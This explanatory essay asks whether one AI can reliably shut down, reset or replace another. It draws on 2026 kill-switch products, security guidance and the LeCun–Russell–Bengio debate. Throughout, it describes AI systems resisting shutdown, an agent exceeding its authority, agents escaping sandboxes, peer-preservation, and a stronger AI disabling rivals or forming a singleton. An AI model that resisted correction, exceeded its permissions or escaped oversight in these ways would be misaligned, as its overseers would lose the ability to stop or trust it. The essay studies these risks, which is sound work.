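# Can a more capable AI reliably shut down, reset or replace a less capable one?

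## What it means for one AI to shut down, reset or replace another

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by acting through other software, such as by sending messages, changing records or making payments. Some people fear that an agent could do serious harm and that nobody would be able to stop it. AI safety researchers call it loss of control when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. One common response is that a stronger or more specialised AI could switch the dangerous one off.

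OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security teams, describes an agent that processes a company's invoices. The agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that the invoices keep moving. The vendor and the amount may be within the rules, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. If the company also ran a more capable AI, which is not part of OpenAI's example, a manager could tell that AI to stop the invoice agent. It might shut the agent down by ending its program, reset it by wiping its memory and restarting it, or replace it by giving the invoices to another agent. Could it do any of these reliably, and would that solve the problem?

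The invoice agent is the target here, the system that someone wants to shut down, reset or replace. The stronger system is the overseer AI, a term that covers any AI system meant to stop a target, including an overseer that nobody appointed and that acts for its own ends.

### Goals, capability, access and authority

An optimising system searches through possible actions or plans and picks the ones that score well by some measure. A route planner does this when it compares routes and keeps the shortest, whereas a simple thermostat follows a fixed rule. How well this description fits agents built on language models is an open question, but they often behave in a similar way. For example, OpenAI describes agents that interpret new information, choose among tools and take actions their developers may not have anticipated.

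A system has a goal if it picks actions that tend to bring about some outcome, and picks different ones when circumstances change. It can have a goal in this sense whether or not it has feelings. A final goal is one the system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with a final goal. If the invoice agent's final goal is to get invoices processed, then renewing the subscription is an instrumental goal. Staying switched on may be another, because a stopped agent processes no invoices. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that books flights or one that writes code. The claim that very different final goals give reasons for the same instrumental goals is called instrumental convergence.

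The claim holds only if the system plans far enough ahead to take its own shutdown into account and nothing else in its goals outweighs the reason to avoid it. A corrigible system, one disposed to accept correction or shutdown from those entitled to impose it, would not resist even if resisting helped with its task.

Capability is how well a system achieves goals across many tasks. Access is the set of accounts, machines, files and passwords it can use. Authority is what the people responsible for the system have permitted it to do. The invoice agent had access to the payment system but no authority to renew a contract, because that was not part of its task.

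The overseer AI can also lack the access it needs to shut down a less capable agent. Suppose it outperforms the invoice agent on every existing test, but the agent runs in a cloud account the overseer can't log in to. Someone pastes the agent's logs into a chat window, and the overseer finds the fault in seconds and writes the exact command that would end the program. It has no way to run that command, though a ten-line script with the right login could.

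A capable system can sometimes gain unauthorized access by finding a security flaw or persuading a person to hand over a password. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes how, in July 2026, agents run by OpenAI got around their isolation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But an overseer that broke into the cloud account to stop the invoice agent would be acting outside its authority, as the invoice agent did.

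In ordinary companies, the authority to act may well be scarcer than the technical ability. Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, attributes the slow uptake of automated defence more to organisational politics than to technical difficulty. Defenders who used AI tools as freely as attackers do would risk breaking the systems they protect. It can also be unclear who may stop an agent. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* asks whether the decision belongs to the vendor or to the customer's head of IT when a business buys software with an agent inside it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC wants organisations to decide before deployment who can stop an agent.

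### Four acts that people call "switching it off"

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. The model is a set of weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has the weights file can copy it. A running agent also has active processes, credentials such as passwords and access tokens, and usually some stored memory. Shutting down a system means stopping it but keeping its weights, so that someone could restart it. Resetting it means returning it to an earlier state. Replacing it means giving its work and access to another system, and terminating it means shutting it down and deleting every copy.

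| | Running processes | Stored memory | Weights | Copies elsewhere | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shut down** | End | Stays on disk | Kept | Keep running | Stay valid until they expire or someone revokes them |
| **Reset** | Stop, then start again | Cleared or rolled back, if the reset covers memory | The same, or an older version | Unaffected | Usually carry over to the restarted system |
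| **Replace** | Normally end once the new system takes over | May pass to the new system | Usually kept | Unaffected | The new system needs its own; the old ones may still work |
| **Terminate** | End everywhere | Separate notes may survive | Deleted | Deleted | Still usable by anyone else who holds them |

Credentials are a problem in every row of the table. OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations, because doing one doesn't accomplish the other. If the overseer ends the invoice agent's program at noon, a token the agent passed to another service at 11:55 may still work. If the overseer only cancels the agent's password, a payment already under way can still go through. Someone has to do both, then check on any work the agent had delegated.

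Copies make termination a much taller order than the other acts. A provider can run many agents for many customers from one set of weights, so shutting down one company's invoice agent does nothing to the model behind it. The company could not terminate that model if it wanted to, because it holds no weights to delete. The developer could, provided that nobody had stolen them. Once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, probably nobody can delete every copy. So the claim that one AI could stop another may be quite modest when the target is a single agent and far-fetched when the target is the model. (Security vendors blur this by advertising that their products "terminate" agents, when what the products do is shut them down.)

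A new invoice agent built on the same model, with the same instructions and access, is a replacement in name only, and it might well try to renew the subscription too.

### Why a reset may not cure

Resetting an AI agent helps when the reset clears the cause of the fault. Suppose an attacker hid an instruction in an invoice and the agent stored it in memory. OpenAI lists this among common attacks as context and memory poisoning, in which a harmful influence persists across tasks or users. Clearing the agent's memory removes the stored instruction, but the invoice is still in the inbox, and the agent may open it again. Any notes the agent left in a shared folder or in another agent's memory also survive. If the overseer resets the agent without checking these other places, the same behaviour could return.

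Now suppose that the unwanted goal lies in the weights, because training left the model with a strong tendency to finish its task whatever stands in the way. Wiping the memory does not change that tendency. Loading an older version of the weights removes the tendency only if that version predates it. This can be hard to establish, because the tendency may go unnoticed until a situation brings it out.

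The task, the access and a model inclined to get things done are enough to explain the attempted renewal, even without a poisoned memory. A freshly reset agent would start with all three. ETN's Finnish article *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* reports the security company Check Point's view that agents pursuing an assigned task too single-mindedly are a far more common problem than agents hijacked by an outsider. Check Point sells a remedy for that problem, so its estimate deserves some caution. If it is right, clearing the memory won't fix most misbehaving agents, and someone has to change the task, the permissions or the model.

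### Overseers, rivals and successors

Arguments about one AI stopping another often leave out how the two systems stand to each other, and a good deal turns on it.

In the invoice case, both systems work for the same company, and people appoint the overseer, give it access and tell it when to act. Because access and authority are settled in advance, at least on paper, the remaining uncertainty is whether the overseer will notice the misbehaviour and do as told. For this to work, the overseer's goals must favour following the order, or at any rate not conflict with it. The target could have almost any goal, though a corrigible target makes the job far easier. One possible failure is peer-preservation, in which one model protects another from shutdown.

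Rivals have different owners or conflicting goals. Nobody has given the overseer authority over the target, and the target's owner will probably defend it. The overseer has to win access, so its capability and the target's defences matter much more. This category also includes stories in which a powerful AI disables a weaker one for reasons of its own. They assume that the stronger system's final goal gives it a reason to act, perhaps because the weaker one competes for the same computers or might interfere with its plans. Different goals alone are not enough, because two systems can pursue unrelated ends without getting in each other's way.

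When a developer replaces one model with a newer one, people normally make the switch, and the newer model need not do anything to the older one. But the older model may have some influence over the handover, for instance if it helps to build or test its successor. Whether it then has reason to help or resist depends on its final goal and on whether the successor shares that goal. An agent whose final goal is that invoices get paid loses nothing when a better agent with the same goal replaces it, but it would lose something if its final goal included its own continued operation.

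The relation between the two AIs also determines which assumptions are reasonable. For example, it is reasonable to assume that an appointed overseer has the access it needs to shut down, reset or replace the other AI, but not that a rival does.

### How people stop agents in late 2026

At present, the people who stop AI agents are mostly human administrators. Several security companies sell them "kill switches". CrowdStrike (2026) presents its version as quick control over access to AI models and as groundwork for containing agents more fully. It went on sale on 3 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. When an authorised administrator triggers it, the product stops the agent, keeps it from launching again on the chosen machines and cuts it off from the company's network. The software logs every action. At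 launch, the stop works at a gateway, a checkpoint that an agent's requests pass through. CrowdStrike promises to add the same control "soon" on the machine where the agent runs.

TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists rival products, most of which likewise let a customer suspend an agent or take away its access. One, from Trust3 AI, can also act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set threshold. Developers of AI models also use automated monitors that can pause a session.

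In ETN's report, Check Point argues that a hijacked agent must be stopped immediately and automatically, because people cannot react at machine speed. For an overeager agent, the company prefers to keep the kill switch as a last resort, because stopping the agent also halts useful work, and safeguards that interrupt too readily tempt users to bypass them. It proposes blocking the dangerous step and offering the agent a safe one instead. In Check Point's own experiments, this prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and the agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did with no safeguards. The experiments were research trials and did not test a commercial product.

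Speed is of little use without a correct diagnosis. Ariel Parnes of the security firm Mitiga told Cybernews, in *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop, and in time. A more capable AI might help more with this than with the stopping itself. OpenAI's guide describes "guardian agents" that quickly evaluate other agents' requests for access and decide whether to approve them, which is about as close as it comes to an appointed overseer AI. The guide would keep their powers narrow, limiting automated responses to containment steps that people have approved beforehand and leaving serious or unclear incidents for people to judge.

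Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026. The agency wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* adds that stopping the AI process may not be enough. Organisations may also need controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt the link between the agent and the infrastructure that runs its model.

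An agent may run in two places, with its harness on a company's machine and its model on a provider's servers. Ending one process on the company's machine can leave others that the agent started still running. Cutting the link to the model leaves these without the part that chooses the next action, and closing the network means they can do little outside the machine. Neither step revokes a token that another service already holds. For that reason, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends in IT Brew that credentials expire after a set time, so that an agent loses its access even if nobody has managed to stop it.

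None of these tools is a universal off switch, though legislators in the United States have proposed requiring developers of the most powerful systems to keep a way to halt them. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal switch is close to impossible today and compared it to shutting down the internet worldwide. Each organisation can stop the agents it controls, and can test this beforehand. Homeland Security News Wire recommends a stand-down drill, in which the organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer reach any system and are no longer doing anything. The drill has to cover agents working as a team, because testing one agent at a time can miss what several can do together.

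## The view that a second machine can always stop the first

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has argued since at least 2016 that if somebody builds a dangerous AI, somebody else can build another to stop it. He put the case most strongly in September 2019, when he was Facebook's chief AI scientist. The occasion was *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019), an opinion piece he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. It argues that evolution gave animals a survival instinct and with it an urge to dominate, and that AI has neither because it didn't evolve.

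When LeCun shared the piece on Facebook, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whose AI textbook is widely used, objected that a machine needs no such instinct to resist being switched off. His example was a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, asked LeCun to respond. A LessWrong post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, reproduces most of what followed.

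LeCun replied that a robot that has delivered the coffee has no more reason to stay on, so people can turn it off. He said competent designers would build safeguards into a powerful machine's objective and keep a way to add more when something unforeseen went wrong. He also argued that physics limits every machine and leaves it open to attack. Finally, he said people could build a second machine solely to neutralise the first. With similar computing resources, he wrote, the second machine "will win every time" because specialised machines always beat general ones.

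LeCun later described the list as a series of escalating solutions in case the safeguards in the objective failed. He thought such a failure unlikely, so the second machine was a backup he hardly expected anyone to need. Someone who distrusts the safeguards and plans to use the second machine instead depends on it much more than he did.

### Why a specialist should win

LeCun gave clearer reasoning for the claim in an earlier Facebook post, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. LeCun pointed out that people already build machines with superhuman skill in narrow domains, such as a $30 toy that beats its owner at chess. He argued that if somebody built a malevolent general AI, others could build a narrow one whose only purpose was to destroy it. The narrow AI would devote all its resources to that, while its opponent would have to spend some of its own on taking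 over the world.

LeCun said that post was not really serious, so Muehlhauser, a former executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did not answer the proposal. But LeCun made the same claim in a question-and-answer session on Quora, probably also in 2016. According to City AM's *Phew! Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat*, he again assumed equal computing resources and compared the winning machine to a tiger, a shark or a virus that kills a more intelligent human.

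Here is a made-up example of how this is meant to work. Suppose the target and the defender each have 100 units of computing power. The target uses 60 for its own project and 40 to protect itself, while the defender uses all 100 to attack. Without being any cleverer, the defender then has two and a half times as much computing power for its attack as the target has for its defence.

The advantage shrinks if the target can pause its larger plans. If it does so for a week and spends all 100 units on survival, it is evenly matched with the defender. A unit of attack also doesn't always cancel a unit of defence. For example, a spare copy of the target may take little effort to make but a lot of effort to find.

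The comparison with chess has another weakness. A chess program can win by being very good at one small thing, because the board has 64 squares and the rules never change. An AI loose on the internet might rent servers, write software or talk people into helping it, and the defender may need most of the same skills to stop it. The defender would then have a narrow goal but broad abilities, and its only remaining advantage would be that it could put all its effort into that goal.

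One commenter on the LessWrong post guessed that LeCun was thinking of image recognition, where a network of fixed size will probably get worse at recognising cats if it also learns to recognise dogs. The commenter doubted that this applies to a general AI, and LeCun offered no evidence in the exchange that it does.

LeCun's 2019 argument is easy to confuse with the more popular idea that a stronger AI can switch off a weaker one. A chess toy has almost no general capability, because it does well at only one task. Yet LeCun's argument favours a narrow defender like this over a more capable general system, provided the defender has similar computing power and nothing else to do, whereas the popular idea favours the general system.

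### Physics, viruses and police

LeCun made his remarks on physics in reply to a commenter who asked what advantage superintelligence gives in a fistfight. Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*, an abridged repost, preserves them. Computers give off heat, which limits how much computing fits into a given volume. Communication takes energy, which limits bandwidth, and no signal travels faster than light. A message between data centres 3,000 kilometres apart takes at least ten milliseconds each way, which is a long time for a processor.

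These limits rule out a small machine with unlimited computing power, but they don't cap total computing power, since a system can spread over many buildings if it tolerates the delays. They also apply equally to the defender and the target, so they can't explain why the defender should win.

LeCun next argues that a smarter machine needs more space and electricity, and is therefore easier to attack physically. This reasoning, that the machine is too large to hide, seems to work well for a system confined to one known data centre, where somebody can cut the power.

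A physical attack works less well against a system whose weights are stored on disks elsewhere, because a copy that isn't running draws no power and takes up little room. LeCun himself noted that a physical attack doesn't take much intelligence, so if the target is that exposed, a person with access to the building may do as well as a second AI.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could predict the behaviour of an intelligence far beyond humanity's. LeCun replied that a virus can't predict human behaviour either but can still kill a human. By the same reasoning, he thought a system built only to disable a superintelligent AI, with access to the same resources, would "almost certainly succeed".

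The virus is good evidence against the idea that the more intelligent side must win. It is much weaker evidence for "every time", or even for "almost certainly", because most people who catch a virus recover. And if a simple thing can destroy a far more intelligent one, a target might also destroy a sophisticated defender by equally simple means.

When Bengio summarised the debate, he described the proposed defenders as military robots. LeCun objected that they would be more like law enforcement, with jurisdiction over AI systems but not humans. This limits the defender's authority, but it does not determine what access the defender needs or who else its actions affect. A defender that shuts down an AI in a hospital's computers stays within its jurisdiction, but patients may still suffer.

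Police forces show that a society can keep order without preventing every crime. LeCun made a similar point about corporations and governments, which he called superhuman entities that people keep in check through laws. He added that these checks occasionally fail, and that such failures are a more immediate threat to humanity's existence than AI.

### What has to be true for the defender to win

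LeCun's argument depends mainly on the defender and the circumstances of the contest. It assumes very little about the target's goals. The target may be hostile, indifferent or careless, and it need not be corrigible.

The second machine needs resources similar to the first's, and someone must have kept them in reserve. A commenter on LessWrong asked which resource people would have withheld from the first machine but could still give the second. This is no problem if the first machine is an ordinary company's invoice agent, since plenty of other computers are free. But a developer that runs its most powerful system on its largest data centre may have nothing comparable to spare. It could take computers away from that system, but that alone would do much to stop it.

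People must also identify the target in time. LeCun compares two machines that are already facing each other, but security specialists describe finding the right agent as the hard part in practice. At the end of the thread, Bengio raised a related worry that as agents grow more powerful, they can exploit flaws in their objectives more easily and each mistake does more harm, which leaves society little time or warning to react.

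The defender must have only the goal its builders intended, and must keep that goal under pressure. If "disable the rogue system" becomes "disable anything that resembles the rogue system", the defender may stop the rogue system but do a great deal of damage in the process.

Lastly, the defender has to stop once it has disabled the target. LeCun's point about the coffee robot helps his case, because a defender that has finished its job has no reason to stay on. But it may be hard to say when the job is done. Shutting down one running system has a clear end, but a defender told to make sure that no copy of the target's weights exists anywhere could always find a reason to search one more server. That would be the sort of open-ended objective LeCun said only a very stupid designer would give a powerful machine without safeguards.

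### Biased judges and armed defenders

Bengio accepted that people have more control over machines than over one another, because they can design and train a machine's objective, but he worried that future AI systems might be clever enough to foil attempts to do so. LeCun replied that people could then build similarly powerful AI systems to set the objectives, and compared these to the discriminator in a GAN.

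A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that improve by training against each other. The generator produces fake examples, such as pictures of faces, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. LeCun's suggestion is more about preventing bad behaviour than stopping it, but a defender needs the same kind of judgement to tell a rogue system from a harmless one.

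Bengio answered that learned judges of this kind tend to be biased. He gave the example of actor-critic methods, in which one part of a system (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how well things will go. The methods he had in mind use the critic's estimate only as a baseline. Suppose an action earns 10 points in a situation where the critic expected 8. The actor learns from the difference of 2. If the critic had wrongly expected 5, the actor would learn from a difference of 5, but the error would shift the result of every action in that situation by the same amount. This adds noise but doesn't change which actions do best on average. An actor that tried to maximise the critic's own estimate would instead tend to choose actions the critic overrates.

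Bengio added that training a generator against a fixed discriminator doesn't work unless the training also rewards variety. Otherwise, the generator settles on one kind of output that the discriminator accepts and keeps producing it. The example suggests how a rogue AI could exploit a defender's blind spots, though Bengio did not say so. The defender's builders could keep retraining it, as happens with the discriminator in a normal GAN, but the comparison doesn't guarantee that the defender would stay ahead.

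The other worry was that the defender might also have the wrong goal. Russell had called Zador's idea of robots that protect people from other robots "frankly terrifying", and joked that the National Rifle Association would approve. Russell did not spell out the danger, but Bengio took him to mean that such defenders could leave people worse off, because they would carry weapons and could be as badly aligned as the machines they were meant to stop.

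LeCun's reply about police and jurisdiction describes the goal the defender should have, but not how to make sure the defender has it. He gave a better answer elsewhere in the thread, arguing that people can correct a machine's objective directly but can influence one another only through education, rewards and punishments. He wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that a machine's handlers could teach it to behave without reprogramming it. He expected mistakes, as there had been with early jetliners, and thought engineers would fix them.

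LeCun cited Facebook's decision several years earlier to stop maximising clicks as evidence that objectives can change quickly. Russell thought this proved his own point, because Facebook had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun thought it unremarkable that bad side effects had appeared and the company had taken measures against them. Both readings fit the facts, but LeCun's remedy would work on a defender with the wrong goal only if the defender were corrigible, meaning that it let people change its objective.

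Bengio suspected that much of the disagreement came down to how much risk each side would accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the alignment problem, but that Russell would not. A defender that succeeded 99.9% of the time would be good enough for a company with a misbehaving invoice agent. Over a thousand independent contests, though, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63%, which is far too high if a single failure could be catastrophic.

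### From specialised defenders to smarter ones

LeCun has repeatedly argued that intelligence and the wish to dominate are separate. In a social media post that The Decoder reported, he wrote that the drive to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence", and observed that the smartest person in a company is not automatically the boss. He still expects AI systems to become more intelligent than humans. If he is right about dominance, rogue systems should be rarer, but that does not show whether a defender would beat one. It also does not answer Russell's objection, because a system can resist shutdown merely to finish its task.

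His argument about the defender changed more. In January 2024 he told TIME that if someone built a badly behaved AI, by accident or on purpose, there would be "smarter, good AIs taking them down", as police or armies do. The defender now wins because it is smarter, and the argument no longer relies on equal resources or specialisation. He also used the military comparison he had rejected in 2019.

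The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if anyone could download a powerful AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own powerful weapons despite the police's legal monopoly. Asked whether that was going well, he said that guns were a much bigger danger to people in North America than AI. That may be true, but it does little to show that the police always win.

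Two months later, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he spoke of "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". He argued that many developers would build AI systems, that some would get the safeguards right, and that people could use the good systems against any that went rogue. He said bad people would not have better technology than good people. He imagined everyone having an AI assistant, at least as smart as any hostile system, that would screen out manipulation the way a spam filter screens out junk mail.

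In the same conversation, LeCun said that breakthroughs spread very quickly, and that others had reproduced AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, within three months. This fits his 2019 argument better than his newer one. If everyone soon has the same technology, a defender will probably match its target, which is all the 2019 argument required, but it probably won't stay smarter for long. LeCun also described the history of technology as a cat-and-mouse game of advances and countermeasures, which sounds much less certain than the defender winning every time.

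In 2024, LeCun agreed with critics that large language models are not controllable. He placed his hopes in a different design, which works out its answers by optimising an objective that includes safeguards. The "guardian agents" that companies can now use to check other agents' requests are mostly built on language models, so by his account they would be poor candidates for a defender that must reliably pursue its intended goal.

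In October 2026, LeCun relied on other arguments. He discussed the recent incidents with rogue agents in an interview with Fortune (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). According to Constantin (2026), *'I think he's completely deluded'*, LeCun blamed the incidents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain the agents. In 2019 he had said that essentially no AI system was autonomous and that none could depart from its trained behaviour of its own accord. That is difficult to maintain after agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems. If leaky sandboxes were the cause, the obvious remedy is a better sandbox, and a second AI to stop the first is at most a supplement.

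LeCun dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction when he spoke in Seoul on 12 October, 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that present systems are not smart enough to control humanity, that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that progress is too gradual for an all-powerful AI to appear overnight. He thought developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft, given proper safety standards. 박 does not report him mentioning a second machine.

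## The view that the stronger machine is itself the danger

A machine that could defeat any dangerous AI would have to be very powerful. LeCun expected it to do its job and stop. An older argument in AI safety suggests that a powerful enough system might disable other AI systems for its own reasons, and would then have the same reasons to keep people from disabling it. On this view, a stronger AI may well be able to shut down a weaker one, but people could still be in danger from the stronger one.

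### From a chess robot to two AIs

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference presentation, illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

An intelligent system, in Omohundro's sense, takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. A robot whose goal is to play chess can't play once it is turned off, so it will try to prevent that. It will also protect its goal, because a future version with a different goal might not play chess at all. And it will gather energy, matter and other resources, because these help with almost any goal. The goal of playing chess gives it no reason to avoid hurting people along the way.

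Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and said they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) found the word misleading. He noted that people fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they have a drive to do it. His version of instrumental convergence is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such intermediate goals because they help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He also thought that a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that they help.

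Bostrom returned to the thesis in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, published a summary of the book which states that anything useful for almost every final goal is likely to be a subgoal of "all agents", a much stronger claim than Bostrom's "many".

The argument is usually made about one AI and the people around it, but it also applies to two AIs. Suppose a modest AI runs a warehouse and a far more capable one, in the same data centre, searches for mathematical proofs. The warehouse system has a reason to avoid shutdown because it can't ship anything once it is stopped. The proof-finder has a reason to disable the warehouse system if that system could take over the proof-finder's computers or alert its operators. Bostrom concludes that even an agent that only calculates digits of pi would, in many situations, have a reason to eliminate potential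 threats to itself and its goals. The warehouse system could be a potential threat without having done or planned any harm, so good behaviour wouldn't protect it. The argument therefore predicts both that the warehouse system will resist shutdown and that the proof-finder will try to shut it down.

The strength of the proof-finder's motive to disable the warehouse system depends on the gap between them. A much weaker system is easier to disable but also less of a threat. If disabling the warehouse system takes an hour of computing that could go into proofs, and it has almost no chance of ever getting in the way, the proof-finder does better to leave it alone. Bostrom warned that when an agent may face powerful rivals, strategic considerations complicate its reasons in ways nobody fully understood.

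### The singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency, the singleton, can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it controls the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic.

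Bostrom argues that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to keep others from catching up. An AI that had just disabled its only serious rival would have the same reason to disable the next one, and it would probably find it easier to stop people from building that rival than to fight it later. (It might also decline to build a stronger successor itself, a possibility that the economist Joshua Gans has modelled.)

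LeCun assumed that people could always build a second machine, but a singleton could prevent them. In *Debate between Yann Le Cunn, Stuart Russell and more*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2019 exchange, one commenter thought LeCun's second machine resembled Bostrom's idea of first building a system that keeps anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Another doubted this and took LeCun to mean a check on a single other AI. To stop every future rogue system, a machine would have to monitor every developer in the world for as long as the danger lasts, which it could hardly do without the powers of a singleton.

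Bostrom thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, and he didn't think this was necessarily bad. A good one could prevent arms races, for example. But when one state goes wrong, other states can overtake it or intervene, and some of its people can leave. A bad singleton would face no such outside pressure, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

### The coffee robot with numbers

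Russell described his coffee robot as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves between states, chooses an action in each one and collects rewards. The robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some chance of switching it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell says the optimal robot presses the button however small the chance of being switched off.

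Suppose the chance is 1%, nothing else can go wrong, and pressing the button has no drawback. A robot that leaves the human alone delivers the coffee 99% of the time, while one that presses the button delivers it 100% of the time. The gain is tiny, but a robot rewarded only for coffee has no reason to give it up. If pressing the button made the robot spill the coffee 2% of the time, it would do better to leave the human alone.

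Zador objected that attacking people is risky. They might retaliate, or they might build "protector robots" whose only objective is to prevent other robots from killing humans, and which would presumably be at least as well armed. If a protector destroys an attacking coffee robot with probability *q*, the attacker delivers the coffee with probability 1 − *q*, compared with 99% for a robot that leaves the human alone. Attacking therefore improves the robot's chances only if *q* is below 1%. If a protector destroyed one attacker in twenty, attacking would lower the robot's chance of delivering the coffee from 99% to 95%.

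However, this deterrent weakens as shutdown becomes more likely. If the robot's chance of being shut down is *p*, it does better by attacking whenever *q* is less than *p*. Suppose the robot is misbehaving and people are about to switch it off, so that *p* is 90%. Even if the protector destroys 80% of attackers (*q* = 80%), the robot gains by attacking, because a 20% chance of delivering the coffee is better than a 10% chance. Zador's protectors would therefore be much less likely to deter a robot that people urgently need to stop than one they have little reason to switch off.

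Bengio read into Russell's reply a worry that the armed defenders could themselves have the wrong objectives. The coffee robot's reasoning also supports this worry. A defender can't protect anyone once it has been switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that, and it has weapons it could use to do so.

A stronger AI that protects people may also have a reason to disable weaker machines before they do any harm. Suppose there are 1,000 coffee robots, and each has a 0.1% chance of killing someone. If disabling them takes no effort or resources and the protector's objective gives no weight to coffee, its best choice is to disable all 1,000, even though on average 999 of them would never have killed anyone.

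Zador also thought Russell's solution was technically valid but unnatural, like solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638. He added that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, because it could protect its off switch with an impenetrable forcefield. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. He claimed only, and correctly, that pressing the button is optimal in the MDP he had defined. That MDP can't show how often real systems face such a choice.

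### When a weaker AI would submit

An AI with a reason to resist won't always fight. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, asks when a powerful AI would choose aggression over cooperation. He proposes that this depends mainly on how the expected utility of cooperating compares with that of aggression, allowing for the chance that aggression fails. Expected utility is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

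The same comparison applies to a target that faces a stronger overseer. Suppose the target values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and has a 10% chance of winning. Fighting is worth 10 on average, so the target would do better to accept a guaranteed settlement worth 20. It would fight only if its chance of winning were above 20%. But a more ambitious target that values victory at 1,000 would fight even with a 10% chance, because fighting would be worth 100 on average.

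The target's prospects under a settlement depend on what the overseer plans to do to it. If the overseer only shuts it down, someone may restart it later, and it can resume pursuing its goal. If the overseer terminates it, it gains nothing by submitting, so even a small chance of winning is a reason to fight. A reset that gives it different goals may be almost as bad, judged by its current goals. Replacement by a better system with the same final goal may not set that goal back at all.

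Shulman suggests that people who can't build robustly safe AI could build systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy. They could also credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what a system gains by cooperating and what it would gain by successful aggression.

An overseer may find it hard to make a credible promise to a target, because the target can't enforce the deal once it is off, and the overseer may find it safer to delete the weights than to keep its promise. Bostrom suggests that an agent could make honouring its past commitments one of its final goals and let others verify the change. Omohundro credits Shulman with a more hostile version, in which an agent changes its goals to value retribution, even when that harms it, and reveals the change to its opponent. A weak AI that did this might deter a stronger one from attacking. Either kind of bargain could be bad for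 people, since two AIs could agree on terms that leave a dangerous target's weights intact.

### Which goals give a reason to resist

Some goals give no reason to resist shutdown. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), from Omohundro's website, concedes that the argument fails for "perverse" goals such as turning oneself off, but dismisses these as irrelevant to most real systems. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, discuss an agent whose reward is zero in shutdown and negative everywhere else. The agent does best to shut down immediately, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

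Some more ordinary goals also give a system no reason to resist shutdown. The argument applies only if the system has a goal about future states of the world, because a system that scores only its current answer loses nothing if someone stops it afterwards. The system also needs a model of its own shutdown. A chess program that considers only positions on the board will not try to stop someone from unplugging it, however well it plays. And as Zador's protectors show, the system must gain more by resisting than it loses.

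LeCun replied to Russell that the robot's goal is finished once the coffee arrives. Bostrom had discussed a similar case in a footnote about an AI whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check and recheck that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check gains less than the one before, but an AI that maximises expected utility would keep checking as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

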